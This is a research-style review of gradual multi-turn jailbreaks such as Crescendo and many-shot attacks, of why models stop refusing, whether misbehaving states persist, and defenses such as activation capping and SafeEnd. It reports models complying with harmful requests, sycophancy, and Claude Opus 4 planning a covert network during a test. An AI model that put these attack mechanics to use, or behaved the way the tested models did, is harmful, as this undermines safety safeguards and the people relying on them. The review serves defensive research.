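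None of the questions in these sessions was harmful. A model that says it likes Python has changed its manner, but it may still refuse dangerous requests as firmly as before. The study is relevant to gradual jailbreaks mainly because it shows that a change in behavior can appear early and persist, and that a shorter context doesn't necessarily reverse it.

### Misjudged requests in multi-turn escalation

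In all three explanations, the assistant changes by becoming another character, imitating a pattern or paying less attention to its instructions. A fourth possibility is that the assistant stays the same but the model misjudges the request. A careful assistant would then comply because the request looks harmless.

Multi-turn escalation can easily produce such mistakes. In the conversation about Lyon, the user ends by asking which place on the list suits a first visit. That question doesn't itself mention restaurants, so a model could answer it without becoming more willing to recommend restaurants in general.

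Bullwinkel and colleagues found signs of misjudgment inside two models. They studied five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with a version of it trained with circuit breakers. This training changes how a model represents harmful exchanges internally, so that it can no longer continue them coherently. Circuit breakers had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 64% against the original model.

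Bullwinkel and colleagues used a classifier of the models' activations that distinguished harmful from benign single-turn exchanges with more than 99% accuracy. They applied it to the final reply of each Crescendo conversation, varying how much of the earlier conversation they included. The classifier generally labeled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful as they included more, and the largest drop usually came from adding just one earlier exchange. The share of tokens labeled harmful rose again when they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same harmful content. They conclude that each step of the escalation lacks openly harmful content, so the model's activations stay in a region typical of harmless exchanges and nothing triggers a refusal.

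Two further tests examined the role of the model's own replies. In the first, the researchers put the whole history into a single user message, which removed the markers showing which parts the assistant had written. The results barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. If the model had been treating its earlier replies as evidence of its own character, removing the markers might have made more difference. However, the text still read like a conversation with an assistant, and Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking more from style than from labels.

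In the second test, the researchers blocked attention from the final reply to the assistant's earlier replies. In some conversations the classifier then rated the final reply as more harmful, which suggests that the earlier replies had been making it seem benign. In others the rating changed little, so the user's messages probably had more influence.

An openly harmful request on another subject, made suddenly late in an escalating conversation, would help distinguish character inference from misjudgment. The model should comply if it has become a generally compliant character, but refuse if it has only misjudged a series of innocent-looking requests. Tracking the model's position on the Assistant Axis during the same conversation would also help distinguish the two explanations, since misjudgment doesn't require movement along the axis.

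The evidence from Bullwinkel and colleagues has several weaknesses. It comes from five conversations and two closely related models. The researchers trained the classifier on single exchanges, so it may respond to some other difference between those and long conversations. They acknowledge that it may not capture how the model itself represents harm. They also did not report a control in which an unrelated, harmless conversation preceded the same reply. If such a conversation lowered the classifier's estimate just as much, the cause would be the presence of earlier text, not the gradual escalation.

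### Whether the model still recognizes the harm

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with three multi-turn attack methods, including Crescendo. They measured activations at the end of the user's message, before the model began to answer, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues had examined the model's reply.

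Husieva and Alvarez computed directions that separate harmful conversations from benign ones on matching topics, then tested them on new goals. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC generally rose as the conversations went on, and it was highest when the model received the full history. They conclude that these attacks do not work by preventing the model from detecting harmfulness.

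However, AUROC measures only how conversations rank. Suppose a model internally scores benign conversations between 1 and 2 and escalating attacks between 3 and 4, and refuses only above 10. Every attack scores higher than every benign conversation, so AUROC is 1, but the model refuses none of the attacks. Activations can contain information about harm that is too weak to affect the reply.

The two studies also used different measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a classifier trained on single exchanges. In the later study, directions computed from multi-turn conversations gave the clearest separation, while those computed from single prompts were less reliable. Both findings could therefore be correct. As a conversation escalates, the model may represent the harm in a way that researchers can detect but that differs from how it represented harmful requests during safety training. Refusal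 behavior learned from single prompts might then not be triggered.

A model can also recognize harm fully and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in models' activations for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusing it. To show that the two differ, they added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". According to their online summary, steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though that direction can make a model refuse.

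A jailbreak could therefore make the model underestimate harm, or suppress the refusal without changing the model's estimate of harm. Husieva and Alvarez found that their harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with directions separating successful attacks from failed ones, which fits the second possibility. But their study is correlational, since they did not change either signal during a conversation to see whether the model would start to refuse.

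Gradual jailbreaks may work differently from other attacks. *HARC* (2026) compared three jailbreaks that are not gradual and found that one suppressed the refusal signal, one the harmfulness signal and one both. In the first two, both signals came back strongly once the model was writing its answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in escalating conversations, the activations for most of the answer still resembled those for harmless text. The studies measured harmfulness differently, so the contrast is tentative, but escalation may keep a model from representing its answer as harmful even while writing it.

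## Whether a misbehaving state is permanent

A model that has started to comply with harmful requests might keep complying for the rest of the conversation or return to refusing. In mathematics, a state is absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves. The best-known argument that misbehavior is absorbing is based on character inference.

### The Waluigi argument

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named the argument after Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games, and his villainous counterpart Waluigi. The post builds on the simulator view, in which a model's output mixes all the characters that fit the text so far. If a prompt sets up a chatbot that hates croissants, its first replies fit both a character that hates croissants and one that secretly loves them and is pretending to hate them.

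Nardo gives three reasons why setting up the sincere character also makes the pretender more likely. Text that states a rule often then shows someone breaking it. Stories tend to give a hero an opponent with the opposite traits. Once a prompt has specified a complicated character, reversing its values takes little extra information.

The argument for permanence has five steps:

1. A good character never misbehaves.
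2. A deceptive character may behave well for a while, but can misbehave at any point.
3. One bad act therefore rules out the good character for the rest of the conversation.
4. No good act rules out the deceptive character, because it may be pretending.
5. The mixture can move from good to bad but never back, so a long enough conversation ends with the deceptive character in control.

Nardo adds that training on human feedback can't remove the deceptive characters, since a character that is pretending gives the answers that raters reward.

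As evidence, Nardo cites early conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In some of them the chatbot became rude or hostile, and Nardo never saw it become polite again. But people mostly share conversations in which something strange happened, and many probably end the conversation soon afterward, so these transcripts are weak evidence of how often the chatbot recovered.

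### Why collapse is not inevitable

Commenters on the post found a mistake in the last step. Suppose the good character always outputs A, and the deceptive one outputs A or B with equal probability. Each A is then twice as probable under the good character, so seeing one halves the odds that the character is deceptive.

| Outputs so far | Probability of the deceptive character if all were A | Chance that at least one was B |
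|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 49.95% |

The chance of seeing a B at some point never exceeds 50%, the deceptive character's starting probability, however long the conversation lasts. A risk of collapse at every step makes collapse certain only if the risk doesn't shrink too quickly. Here the risk roughly halves with each A, and after five A's the chance that the next output is a B is only 1 in 66.

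The fourth step of the argument is true of single acts but not of long runs. No single A rules out the deceptive character, but that character would produce five in a row only one time in 32. The example does have the asymmetry of the KL divergence that Nardo appeals to, since a single B is infinitely strong evidence against the good character, while each A adds only log 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds in its favor. But these small additions accumulate over a long run. If the language model increasingly undercounts evidence, as in the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, collapse becomes more likely but still not certain.

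One reply in the discussion was that training has already removed characters that misbehave at random, so the remaining deceptive characters would behave perfectly until a particular phrase triggered them. Good behavior would then neither raise nor lower their probability, and collapse would depend on whether the phrase appears, not on the length of the conversation itself.

### The effect of finite memory

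Another defense of the argument relies on a language model's limited context. If the context holds only the last ten outputs, the probability of the deceptive character never falls below 1/1,025, however many A's have come before. The chance of a B is therefore at least 1 in 2,050 at every step, and the chance of at least one B in 10,000 outputs is more than 99%. If the deceptive character outputs only B's once it has been exposed, the context fills with B's and the model never returns to the good character.

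The conclusion depends on this assumption about the exposed character. If the character keeps choosing A or B with equal probability, it will eventually output ten A's in a row, after about 2,046 outputs on average. By then the last B has dropped out of the context, and the model's odds are again 1,024 to 1 in favor of the good character. The model would spend about as much time in one state as in the other, because evidence of both good and bad behavior drops out of its limited context.

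The risk also falls quickly as the context grows. When the context holds 20 outputs, the chance of a B after an unbroken run of A's is about 1 in 2 million per step. Finite memory is therefore a weak reason to expect collapse in models that can read hundreds of earlier exchanges.

Nardo eventually accepted that collapse is not inevitable and described the misbehaving states as "approximately-absorbing", meaning that a model rarely leaves them. A model could also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word endlessly.

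### A good character that sometimes slips

The first step, that a good character never misbehaves, is also open to question. Neither the post nor the comments cover the case where it is false, but the same example can be extended to it. If the good character outputs B 1% of the time, and the two characters are equally likely just before the first B, that B makes the odds 50 to 1 in favor of the deceptive character (0.5/0.01). Each later A multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. After five A's the odds are 1.6 to 1, and after six they are 0.83 to 1, so the good character is again more likely.

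| How often the good character slips | Odds of the deceptive character after one B | A's needed to bring the odds below even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 50 to 1 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 500 to 1 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 to 1 | 13 |
| Never | Infinite | No number is enough |

Permanence therefore depends on how much misbehavior the model's idea of a good character allows. If it allows even a little, the model can recover after a modest number of good acts. A subtler deceiver is harder to rule out. If the deceptive character misbehaves 10% of the time and the good one 1%, a single B gives odds of only 10 to 1 in favor of the deceptive character, but it takes 25 A's to reverse them.

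A model that has to produce the A's itself will rarely recover. At odds of 50 to 1 in favor of the deceptive character, it behaves mostly like that character, and the chance that its next six outputs are all A is about 3%. In the long run, it settles on the good character in only 1 of 51 cases. Recovery usually requires good behavior from another source, such as a developer who replaces some of the model's replies.

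The good behavior must also be something that the deceptive character might not have done. If the travel assistant has been naming restaurants against its training, declining to name another would raise the odds that it is obedient, because a disobedient assistant is less likely to decline. A correct answer about the weather in Lyon would leave those odds unchanged, since both kinds of assistant are equally likely to give one.

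### What each explanation predicts about recovery

Of the three explanations, only pattern imitation predicts much recovery after ordinary conversation, in line with the recency effect that Dai and Patel found. But a model that copies separate rules for harmless and harmful requests might recover much less. The explanations also predict different effects from other changes to the context.

| What happens after the jailbreak | Character inference | Pattern imitation | Attention decay |
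|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals placed in the context | Recovery, if good characters can slip | Recovery, probably fast | Further loss |
| System prompt repeated at the end | Some recovery, as new evidence | Little recovery | Strong recovery |
| Harmful turns replaced by neutral text of equal length | Full recovery | Full recovery | No recovery |

The most direct test would be to jailbreak a model gradually, continue with ordinary turns, and then make a harmful request on a new subject. No published experiment appears to have done this. Existing studies measure either how far misbehavior carries over to the next turn or how well models recover from other kinds of bad history.

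### Persistence from one turn to the next

In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked 15 models with single prompts and then asked another harmful question in the same conversation. After a successful attack, the models answered related follow-up questions 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the attack method, and unrelated ones 20% to 29% of the time.

The researchers asked the unrelated questions whether or not the attack had worked, so the difference may not show that misbehavior stays close to its original subject. In about 9% to 11% of cases, the attack failed and the model still answered the unrelated question, so those answers can't be a continuation of earlier misbehavior. Measuring persistence in the remaining cases would require knowing how often the models answer the same questions in a fresh conversation.

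In a longer test, two Llama 2 models answered only 3% to 4% of the second questions, but once they had answered a second one, they answered 67% to 80% of the third, fourth and fifth. The misbehaving state may have persisted, or the higher rates may reflect selection, since the conversations that reached a third question were those in which the attack had worked unusually well.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured persistence without a jailbreak. They gave three open models series of requests that a model should refuse, drawn from two benchmarks and ordered so that each request resembled the one before. They treated each conversation as a Markov chain of refusals and non-refusals. On the first benchmark, a refusal followed another refusal 90% of the time, and a non-refusal followed another non-refusal 67% of the time. On the second, the figures were 89% and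 70%.

Neither state is absorbing at these rates. On the first benchmark's figures, a run of refusals would last ten replies on average and a run of non-refusals three. The influence of any one reply would be multiplied by 0.90 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.57 each turn, leaving about 6% of it after five turns. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, reverses Nardo's conjecture by assuming that refusal is the absorbing state. The measured rates don't support that assumption for whole conversations either.

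Even these figures probably overstate the influence of history. Because neighboring questions were similar, a model that judged each question separately would also produce runs of refusals and runs of answers. To control for this, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the same question after a refusal and after a non-refusal. If history had no influence, the probability of refusing after a refusal and the probability of not refusing after a non-refusal would add up to 1. They added up to 1.17 on one benchmark and 1.05 on the other, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The carryover also weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing.

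Under deliberate pressure, safety can decline for much longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% by the eleventh turn, and then fell more slowly. If every safe conversation had the same chance of turning unsafe at each turn, and none became safe again, the share would drop to about 20% by the twenty-first turn. A decline slower than this could mean that some conversations recover, or that the most vulnerable ones fail early and leave the more resistant ones. An average over many conversations can't show which happened.

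### Recovery while the bad history remains

Some conversations recover. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated patients declared that they meant to treat themselves and asked for medical guidance over three turns. Across 4,000 conversations with several models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% in the first turn to 63.0% in the second, then fell to 53.1% in the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 2,864 conversations, but only 2,122 ended with an unsafe reply. In the other 742, about 26%, the model had stopped giving unsafe guidance by the last turn. Unsafe behavior was therefore not always permanent, although the last question may have been easier to answer safely and three turns is a short conversation.

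In December 2025, Anthropic published a test in which newer Claude models took over real conversations that older ones had begun. The new model received the older model's replies as its own, so it had to change direction mid-conversation. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, some of which the older models had handled poorly, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. All three models received the same kind of context, so how well a model recovers must depend heavily on its training.

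Anthropic's test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, gave much lower figures than its self-harm test. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. The two tests are hard to compare because the sycophancy conversations were not selected for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Still, Opus 4.5 did best on self-harm and worst on sycophancy, which would be surprising if recovery were a single general ability to return to good character. Anthropic attributes the low score partly to training that made Opus 4.5 less inclined to push back against users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, showed less sycophancy when they continued conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic.

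*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compares several ways of undoing the effects of a bad conversation history. A simulated user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the pressure. Seven open models were each tested on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 pairs of model and question set. A pair counted as restored only if its accuracy and probabilities returned almost exactly to their values in a fresh conversation.

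| Attempt at recovery | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| User admits having been wrong | 2 |
| System message warns about the earlier pressure | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the factual task replaces it | 12 |
| Deletion of the turns with pressure | 14 |

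In most of the failures, the model partly recovered. Results varied widely between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, pressure raised the average probability of the wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.93 on questions about common misconceptions, and a request to ignore the pressure brought it back to 0.11. In Mistral-7B, on harder questions from many subjects, pressure raised the probability from 0.09 to 0.92, and the request lowered it only to 0.75.

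In the five pairs with the most lasting effects, Shnaidman deleted the pressure turns in stages. With the full history and a request to ignore it, the wrong answer was 46 percentage points more probable than in a fresh conversation. This gap fell to 41 points after deleting the strongest turn, 28 after also deleting the medium one, and almost zero after deleting all of them. The effect therefore came from the text in the context and did not persist once that text was deleted, as one would expect when the weights don't change.

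Attention decay can't explain the lasting effect, because neutral conversations of similar length did not make the wrong answer more probable. Copying and character inference can both explain it, because the history contained the model's own replies as well as the user's claims. The model may have been repeating its earlier answers or continuing to play an assistant that gives in. Those answers and the record of giving in remain in the history after the user admits a mistake.

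A model can recover without having the bad history deleted if the new evidence is strong enough. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation but added trusted information about the correct answer, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. Since this information came from the benchmark's own answers, the result shows only that the earlier pressure can be overridden. It may also be easier to correct a model on a disputed fact than to reverse its willingness to comply with harmful requests.

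### Restoring a lost system prompt

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines a case in which the model could not attend to its system prompt, because a software fault had removed the prompt from every turn after the first. The prompt gave Claude Opus 4.5 the role of a personal agent called Paul, and the conversation history still contained much information about Paul. After some automated status checks, the agent began to describe Paul as someone else.

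In a reconstruction, the agent never failed in 20 sessions that kept the prompt on every turn. Without the prompt, it failed in 37 of 40 sessions, about as often after one status check as after 15. But it kept the character in all 20 sessions where the last exchange before the test was a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, rather than a status check. Recent context could therefore sustain the character without the prompt, at least for a turn, which pure attention decay doesn't predict.

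Putting the prompt back restored Paul in all ten sessions where this was tested. A user's objection brought back normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions, and the recovery was often superficial. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered whom the user was talking to. Only one still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their prompt. A similar test after a jailbreak would need to check more than one kind of behavior, since a model that refuses the next request could still comply with a different one.

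The agents that stopped identifying as Paul mostly called themselves Claude, the default assistant. They returned to their trained character when the assigned one lost its support, whereas Nardo's argument predicts a drift away from the trained character toward its opposite. Paul was not a harmful character, so the experiment did not test whether a model also returns to its default from a harmful one.

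### Stable states that are not harmful

Conversations can settle into a stable state without anyone misbehaving. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They looked for attractors, patterns of behavior that conversations settle into whatever the topic. A process drawn into an attractor may later leave it, unlike one in an absorbing state.

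When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations started out similar and then moved toward a region typical of that model. The researchers compared the replies numerically, much as Lu and colleagues had done with user messages. Each model's final replies were closer to one another than to those of the nearest other model. The regions were much the same when the researchers repeated some debates or removed the instruction to argue for one side.

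The regions differed mainly in style. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative, and Nemotron was forceful but agreeable. The models did not simply become more extreme in their opinions, and these end states do not resemble the reversal of values in the Waluigi argument.

A different partner could also pull a model away from its usual end state. In debates between different models, GPT-4.1 nano moved on average 67% of the way toward the region where its partner ended up when debating a copy of itself, while Claude Haiku moved 27%. If misbehaving states are attractors of this kind, what the other speaker writes should affect whether a model leaves them, and some models should leave more easily than others.

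A more dramatic example is the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude Opus 4, described in Anthropic's 2025 system card, a report on the model's pre-release testing. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, in more than 90% of open-ended conversations between two copies of the model, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to short, symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds slightly more warmly than the other did, so a small bias grows with every turn. This is a form of imitation that exaggerates a trait of the trained character instead of reversing it.

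The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated tests, including tests that gave the model a harmful task. In one, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behavior, and Claude Opus 4 first planned a covert online network. Midway through the conversation it said control had become unnecessary, and it ended with lines styled as Buddhist verse. The harmful behavior was not permanent in this case, but the model had already written the plans.

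## What successful remedies reveal about the cause

If attention decay causes gradual jailbreaks, restoring attention to the system prompt should prevent them. If a change of character causes them, holding the model to its usual character should work. Each remedy therefore tests an explanation, but a remedy can succeed without addressing the original cause.

Suppose the travel assistant obeys its ban on naming restaurants as long as the support for obeying exceeds the support for naming them, and these start at 6 and 2. Attention decay could break the rule by lowering the support for obeying to 1, and copying could do so by raising the support for naming restaurants to 7. An intervention that adds 6 to the support for obeying repairs both failures (7 against 2, or 12 against 7), so its success doesn't show which change caused the failure. A remedy is more informative if it reverses only one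 of these changes and does little when that change has not happened.

### Restoring attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues designed split-softmax to counteract attention decay without retraining the model. In every attention head, it replaces the system prompt's share of attention, π(t), with a larger share:

π′(t) = π(t)^k, with k between 0 and 1

The method multiplies the attention weight of each system-prompt token by π(t)^k / π(t) and the weight of every other token by (1 − π(t)^k) / (1 − π(t)), where π(t) is the system prompt's total share of attention. The weights still sum to one. Setting k = 1 changes nothing, and smaller values raise the system prompt's share more. At k = 0.5 the new share is the square root of the old one, so 5% becomes about 22%, and the share for the rest of the context drops from 95% to about 78%.

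Split-softmax boosts attention to the system prompt proportionally more when that attention is lower, but it doesn't cancel the decay. If a head's attention to the system prompt falls from 20% to 2% during a conversation, split-softmax at k = 0.5 turns this into a fall from 45% to 14%.

The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods in 16-turn conversations with Llama 2 70B chat. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, computes the next-token probabilities with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods made the model follow its system prompt better but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered it further. For the same drop in MMLU accuracy, split-softmax made the model follow its prompt at least as well as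 the other methods.

If attention decay causes the drift, split-softmax should help most late in a conversation, when the system prompt has lost the most attention. At settings with similar MMLU losses, split-softmax did better than repetition in the early rounds and worse in the later ones. The early benefit suggests that extra attention strengthens an instruction even when it hasn't faded. The weaker late results could mean that something other than lost attention causes part of the drift, or that split-softmax restores too little of the lost attention.

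Repeating the instructions is harder to interpret because it changes several things at once. It adds instruction tokens, which raises their total share of attention, and it puts some of them close to the reply. It also gives the model new evidence about how the assistant should behave, so character inference, like attention decay, predicts some benefit.

*SinkTrack* (2026) adds information from the context to the attention sink, the first token, which keeps its large share of attention as the model writes. If this made the model follow an instruction it had stopped following, it would suggest that the reply had lacked information from the start of the context. But the method could also have worked by strengthening the instruction enough to outweigh a rival pattern.

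### What a reminder needs to contain

In their study of simulated students with ADHD, Leins and colleagues varied the timing and content of reminders across 1,200 conversations. A fixed schedule gave the model a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. An adaptive schedule gave it one whenever its symptom score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its value at turn 4. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

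The reminder was either two general sentences about staying in character or the full description of the student. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's current symptoms with those at turn 4 and wrote two to four sentences on what to correct. The average score started between 26 and 28 in every condition. The last column shows how much each reminder slowed the decline after turn 8.

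| Reminder | Schedule | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.6 | None |
| General reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| General reminder | Adaptive | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | Adaptive | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | Adaptive | 18.9 | 87% |

Adaptive timing gave no clear advantage, although it usually led to more reminders. The content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing. Bringing the model's attention back to its role should have helped in every condition, so attention decay doesn't explain why a few sentences of correction worked so much better than the full description.

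The specific correction had an unfair advantage, however, because the model that wrote it saw the student's ratings on the same questionnaire used to measure drift. It could therefore tell the student exactly which symptoms to show more often, which made the correction a new instruction as much as a reminder. Its success shows that the model playing the student could still play the role when told how, but it doesn't show why that model had stopped.

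With the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one, which include the steep initial decline. One in-character reply was apparently not enough to keep the next replies in character. This counts against the idea that the model just copies its latest reply, though the older, weaker replies were still in the context and may have outweighed the corrected one.

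### Holding the model to its usual character

Activation capping acts on the Assistant Axis, the direction that tracks how close a model is to its default character. Lu and colleagues update the activations h at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 10, then at position 4 the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6v and moves the model back to 10. At position 13, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Unlike ordinary steering, capping therefore has no effect on a model while it stays in character.

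The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of replies from the default assistant and other characters. This was close to the default assistant's average position. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 harmful questions paired with prompts that told the model to play a character likely to answer them. In the three models studied, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. A large share of the attacks also still worked. For example,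 a 60% cut would lower an 80% success rate to 32%.

Character inference predicts this result, because capping keeps the model close to the character that refuses. But the axis may also carry information about harmlessness that doesn't depend on character. In one conversation, Qwen with capped activations was still willing to play a broker dealing in inside information, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

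In the same conversation without capping, ordinary explanations happened to bring Qwen back to the assistant's normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. Pattern imitation predicts such a recovery, but character inference predicts it only if ordinary explanations are evidence that Qwen is not playing the broker. That is plausible for a character this unusual, but less so for an assistant that is merely too compliant.

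These prompts tell the model which character to play, so the attack almost by definition involves a change of character. The figure of nearly 60% therefore provides little evidence about many-shot jailbreaking, in which nobody tells the model to become someone else. Capping did make replies safer in conversations that had drifted gradually, but those were individual case studies.

### Training against many-shot attacks

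In the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, the intercept C measures a model's initial resistance, and the exponent α measures how quickly demonstrations reduce it. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised C but did not reduce α. The model needed more demonstrations before it complied, but adding demonstrations still reduced its resistance at the usual rate.

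Training on the attack itself also raised C and left α about the same. The researchers trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested the supervised version with up to 30. After enough supervised training, demonstrations of harmless replies no longer made such replies more likely, presumably because the model already gave them by default. Harmful demonstrations still made harmful replies more likely, so the model had learned a strong safe default without learning to ignore the examples.

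Pattern imitation can explain the unchanged exponent if safety training strengthens refusals but leaves the copying circuits intact. Character inference explains it equally well if training lowers the starting odds of a compliant character but each demonstration still shifts those odds as much as before. The unchanged exponent is therefore evidence that the attack bypasses the safe default instead of erasing it, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

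Ackerman and Panickssery later reduced the effect of adding more demonstrations to an attack. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations that ended in an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers and half used invented labels. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples.

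With 48 demonstrations in the context, one of the two judge models rated 56% of the original model's replies to a set of harmful requests as appropriate, compared with 98% after training. For attacks that taught the model to insult users, the share rated appropriate rose from 4% to 100%. After training, adding demonstrations no longer made the bad reply more likely on three of the four test sets. On the fourth it still did, and the researchers estimated that attacks would begin to work at around 256 demonstrations, about four times as many as their 8,192-token context could hold.

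The trained model could still learn a new labeling task from harmless examples as well as it had before training. This weakens the argument that many-shot jailbreaking is inseparable from in-context learning. If the same circuits serve both, the model must have learned to block their output when the examples are harmful. On the character inference account, it may have learned that a long run of harmful exchanges is not evidence about its own character. Either change would flatten the curve. Judges more often preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations, so the training did have a side effect.

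Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the invented labels. Without those labels, their model did not generalize beyond its training data. Another possible explanation is the length of the training examples. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to three times as many, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested only within the range of lengths used in training. A model could learn to resist attacks of every length it was trained on and still fail at several hundred demonstrations.

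Another remedy in the later study bears more directly on who the model takes to be speaking. The researchers tried to steer activations so that the model would see the fake assistant's replies as the user's text rather than its own. The steering was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted normal processing. This failure is weak evidence against character inference, because the steering may never have changed whose text the model took the replies to be.

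Replacing the real role markers with invented labels was much more successful. Even without extra training, the model then replied appropriately to at least 99% of the harmful requests in all three sets. Character inference predicts some benefit, since a reply not marked as the assistant's is weaker evidence about the assistant. But unfamiliar labels had, if anything, made the attack stronger against Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model couldn't make sense of the new labels, in which case it could neither copy the pattern nor infer a character from it.

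### Early and late reminders

Anil and colleagues also tried two defenses that change only the prompt. They tested both against an attack with 205 demonstrations, which succeeded 61% of the time against Claude 2.0 without a defense. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the attack lowered the success rate only to 54%. A warning that the question might be a trick, with a short reminder after the question, lowered it to 2%.

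The refusals had a weak effect, as one would expect if every example counts equally, because 205 examples of compliance far outnumber 20 refusals. The warning differs from the refusals in content as well as position. It gives the model a reason to discount the demonstrations, since replies that someone invented as a trick are no evidence of how the real assistant behaves. The comparison therefore can't show that the warning worked because it came late.

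In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), language models predicted the flips of a biased coin. They tended to disregard an explicit statement of the bias and relied more on the flips they had seen, updating roughly as Bayes' rule requires. If the same holds for jailbreaks, the warning's success can't be explained only by the fact that it is an instruction.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tests the effect of position more cleanly. Its method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example of a harmful request being refused after the attacker's final request. The researchers also tried the same example in two earlier positions. The table shows the percentage of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that succeeded.

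| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| At the start | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| In the middle | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| After the final request | 4.2 | 0.0 |

An explanation that weighs all evidence equally, regardless of position, doesn't fit these results. If position didn't matter, one refusal alongside 32 harmful demonstrations would have the same small effect wherever it appeared. Simple dilution of attention doesn't fit them either, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over a context of a given length gives an example the same share wherever it appears. An attention-based explanation therefore has to assume that heads favor recent text.

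The paper's own theory, in which demonstrations act like small training steps, has the same difficulty. Its formula adds up the effects of the demonstrations, so their order makes no difference. The paper argues that a refusal pushes the model unusually strongly back toward safety, but a refusal at the start would do the same. The paper's account of SafeEnd also supposes that an example placed after the request changes the activations at the request itself. This is impossible because each token in these models attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so SafeEnd must work by changing what the model computes after the request.

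### Inference that forgets

Bayesian inference can favor recent evidence if the model gradually forgets. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes this by raising the previous probabilities to a power γ, between 0 and 1, before each update. In terms of log-odds,

new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + new evidence

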